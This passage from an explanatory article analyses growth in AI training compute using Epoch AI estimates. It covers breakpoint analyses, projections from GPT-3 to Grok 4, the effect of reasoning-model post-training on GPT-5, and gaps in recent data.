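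| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, without the two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× | 5.8 months |
| All notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7× to 3.8× | 7.1 months |
| All notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | 5.9 months |
| All notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5× to 11.8× | 5.6 months |

The 5.3× figure averages faster growth before 2018 with slower growth after, so it describes neither period well. The 4.2× figure better describes recent growth among the largest developers. The 6.9× figure for the years before 2018 may be too high if it includes the AlphaGo programs, which came out late in that period.

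Frontier growth fell towards 4× a year, while growth among all notable models rose towards the same rate. Epoch AI's recommended summary of "4-5x/year" therefore fits both groups in recent years, but in mid-2020 it would have been too low for the frontier and too high for notable models as a whole.

The claim that growth hasn't slowed recently is also weaker than it sounds. Each curve could have only one break, so the test couldn't find a second slowdown after 2020. For notable models since February 2022, the interval for compute growth runs from about 1.5 to 12 times per year.

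### Language models

For several years, training compute grew much faster for language models than for other models. From June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, to May 2024, the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5× a year (7.4× to 12.2×), according to Epoch AI. It doubled every 3.7 months, close to the doubling time OpenAI reported in 2018 for an earlier period.

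Epoch AI attributes most of this to catching up. The first transformer used 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about 900 times less than Google's earlier translation system. As language models became popular, developers scaled them up until they were as large as any other models, and after that they could grow only as fast as the frontier. Compute growth for the ten largest language models slowed around June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021). It then ran at 5.0× a year (3.1× to 7.3×), or 6.7× if the fitted curve also allows a sudden jump in compute.

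Catching up also explains why OpenAI took longer to produce each new GPT model, which Lohn had treated as another sign of slowing. The gap was about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 500 days to GPT-3 and 1,000 days to GPT-4. GPT-1 used almost 500 times less compute than the largest model of its time, so OpenAI could train the next two models with about 100 and 160 times more compute than their predecessors without going far beyond the existing record. GPT-3 was already the largest model, so OpenAI had to wait for the frontier to advance before it could train GPT-4.

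However, the starting point is low partly because of the start date. Epoch AI started in June 2017 because it had only 21 earlier estimates for notable language models. Google's translation system was also a language model, and it held the record on the current list when the transformer appeared. Seq2Seq, another translation model, had been among the largest of 2014. Therefore, a new kind of language model caught up around 2020, rather than language models in general.

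Growth within individual companies was similar, though the estimates are rough. Training compute for the largest models grew 5.3× a year at OpenAI (2.5× to 10.2×), 4.9× at Google DeepMind (3.8× to 6.1×) and 7.1× at Meta (4.8× to 10.1×).

### Projecting GPT-3 forward

As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and projected how much training compute later models would use if it grew four- or fivefold a year. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the two largest models it knew of, both fell between the two projections.

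Both models were already in the data used to estimate the growth rates, so this wasn't a real prediction. With only the data available by June 2020, the rates would have been 3.2× for notable models and 6.9× for the frontier, giving projections for GPT-4 of 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The frontier rate is the natural choice for predicting the largest models, but its projections would have been about three times too high for GPT-4 and almost six times too high for Gemini Ultra.

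Models released since May 2024 are a fairer test of the projections. The next table uses compute figures from Epoch AI's current list and recalculates every projection from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Projection at 4× a year | Projection at 5× a year | Actual growth a year since GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.5× |
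| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 4.2× |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 4.4× |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 3.9× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 4.2× |

The range was accurate for the year after its publication, with the new models nearer its lower end. Training compute grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which also matches the rate for frontier models after 2018.

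These rates depend on rough estimates. If the figure for Grok 4 is off by up to a factor of three, growth since GPT-3 could be from 3.4× to 5.2× a year. Two of the three models on the list that used more than 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Grok 4, also come from one company, xAI.

### The current figures

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. An Epoch AI summary page from September 2026 gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for this rate. The 5× rate is slightly higher than Epoch AI's figures of 4.4× and 4.7× for all notable models since 2010.

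The dashboard counts the five largest language models at any time, not the ten largest models of any kind. Its trend line rises about 10,000-fold, but Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. The figures differ because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020. If the line ends near Grok 4, it must start at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's total.

At 5× a year, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years. A line that starts in 2020 would therefore end in late 2025 or early 2026, so the trend probably doesn't include many models from 2026, despite the November 2026 update.

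Developers have achieved this growth mainly by using more chips, but also by training for longer and using faster hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because developers who start later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute is growing 5× a year, its growth would then slow to about 3.6× a year unless another source of growth made up the difference.

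The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3× a year. Runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, which would allow training compute on one site to grow about 4.6× a year.

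The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. Even if that growth is feasible, companies may not choose to spend their chips on ever larger training runs, and OpenAI did not do so in 2025.

### GPT-5 and the two frontiers

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. According to Epoch AI, every earlier GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to follow the old pattern.

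The reason was probably a change in post-training, the phase after pre-training in which developers improve a model's behaviour and skills. Most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

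OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in programming. Epoch AI expects the next flagship, GPT-6, to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute can't keep growing so much faster than everything else. By one estimate, it grows tenfold every four months, so if it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months.

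People often use "the frontier" to mean either the largest models or the best-performing ones, but these groups have separated since GPT-4. In the two and a half years after its release, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, which is growth of at most 1.6× a year. Training compute for the largest models grew about 5× a year over the same period. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was among the larger models but didn't clearly beat the best ones. The growth rate for the largest training runs therefore no longer describes the models most people use.

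### How reliable are the latest points?

Many leading models are missing from the trend data. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates ends in September 2025 and doesn't include GPT-5. It has no Gemini model after February 2024 and no Claude model after February 2025. It includes 54 models from 2024 but only 22 from the first nine months of 2025, and many of those 22 are smaller models whose developers publish more details.

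When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, estimates are rough even if analysts have some evidence. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI based its estimate on a likely cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and a training run of 90 to 165 days. The low figures multiply to 3.6 million chip-days and the high figures to 16.5 million, more than four times as much.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models, makes it less clear what to count as training compute. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing the answers takes compute that the usual formula for training doesn't cover. The same question came up with AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Language models probably need far less compute to write answers, relative to their updates, than AlphaGo Zero needed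 to play games, but this compute matters more as post-training takes up a larger share of the total.

Synthetic data also makes it hard to define a model's training compute. A company can train a large model, use it to write training text and then train a smaller model on that text. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Either choice is defensible, but the same rule has to apply to every model in a trend line, and companies rarely disclose enough to make that possible.

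These gaps make the period since Grok 4 hard to interpret. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 would have produced a run of 2 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP by then, 4 to 16 times as large as Grok 4's. If nobody had trained anything bigger than Grok 4, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to 3.2× a year. But companies may have kept larger runs secret.

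Informal estimates on the forum LessWrong put some recent training runs at about 10^27 FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* gives that figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure and considers Mythos 5 the model most likely to match it. A run of that size in spring 2026 would mean that frontier training compute had grown about 4× a year since GPT-3.

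That agreement is weak evidence because the estimate starts from what a company could have done with its chips rather than what it did. On NVIDIA's H100, choosing 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers is enough to double the result.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports slower growth of about 3.5× a year from AlexNet to 2026, but it fits its trend to only twelve selected models. It also assumes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a frontier run in 2026, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier. Its first and last points alone would give about 4.7× a year, so the lower result depends on the models between them.

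A new breakpoint test would be the obvious way to settle whether growth has slowed again. The scaling research that Epoch AI lists from April to November 2026 covers chips, data centres, spending and the cost of running models, but includes no such test. The test would need more models, as well as compute figures for the largest undisclosed runs, calculated in the same way as the older figures.
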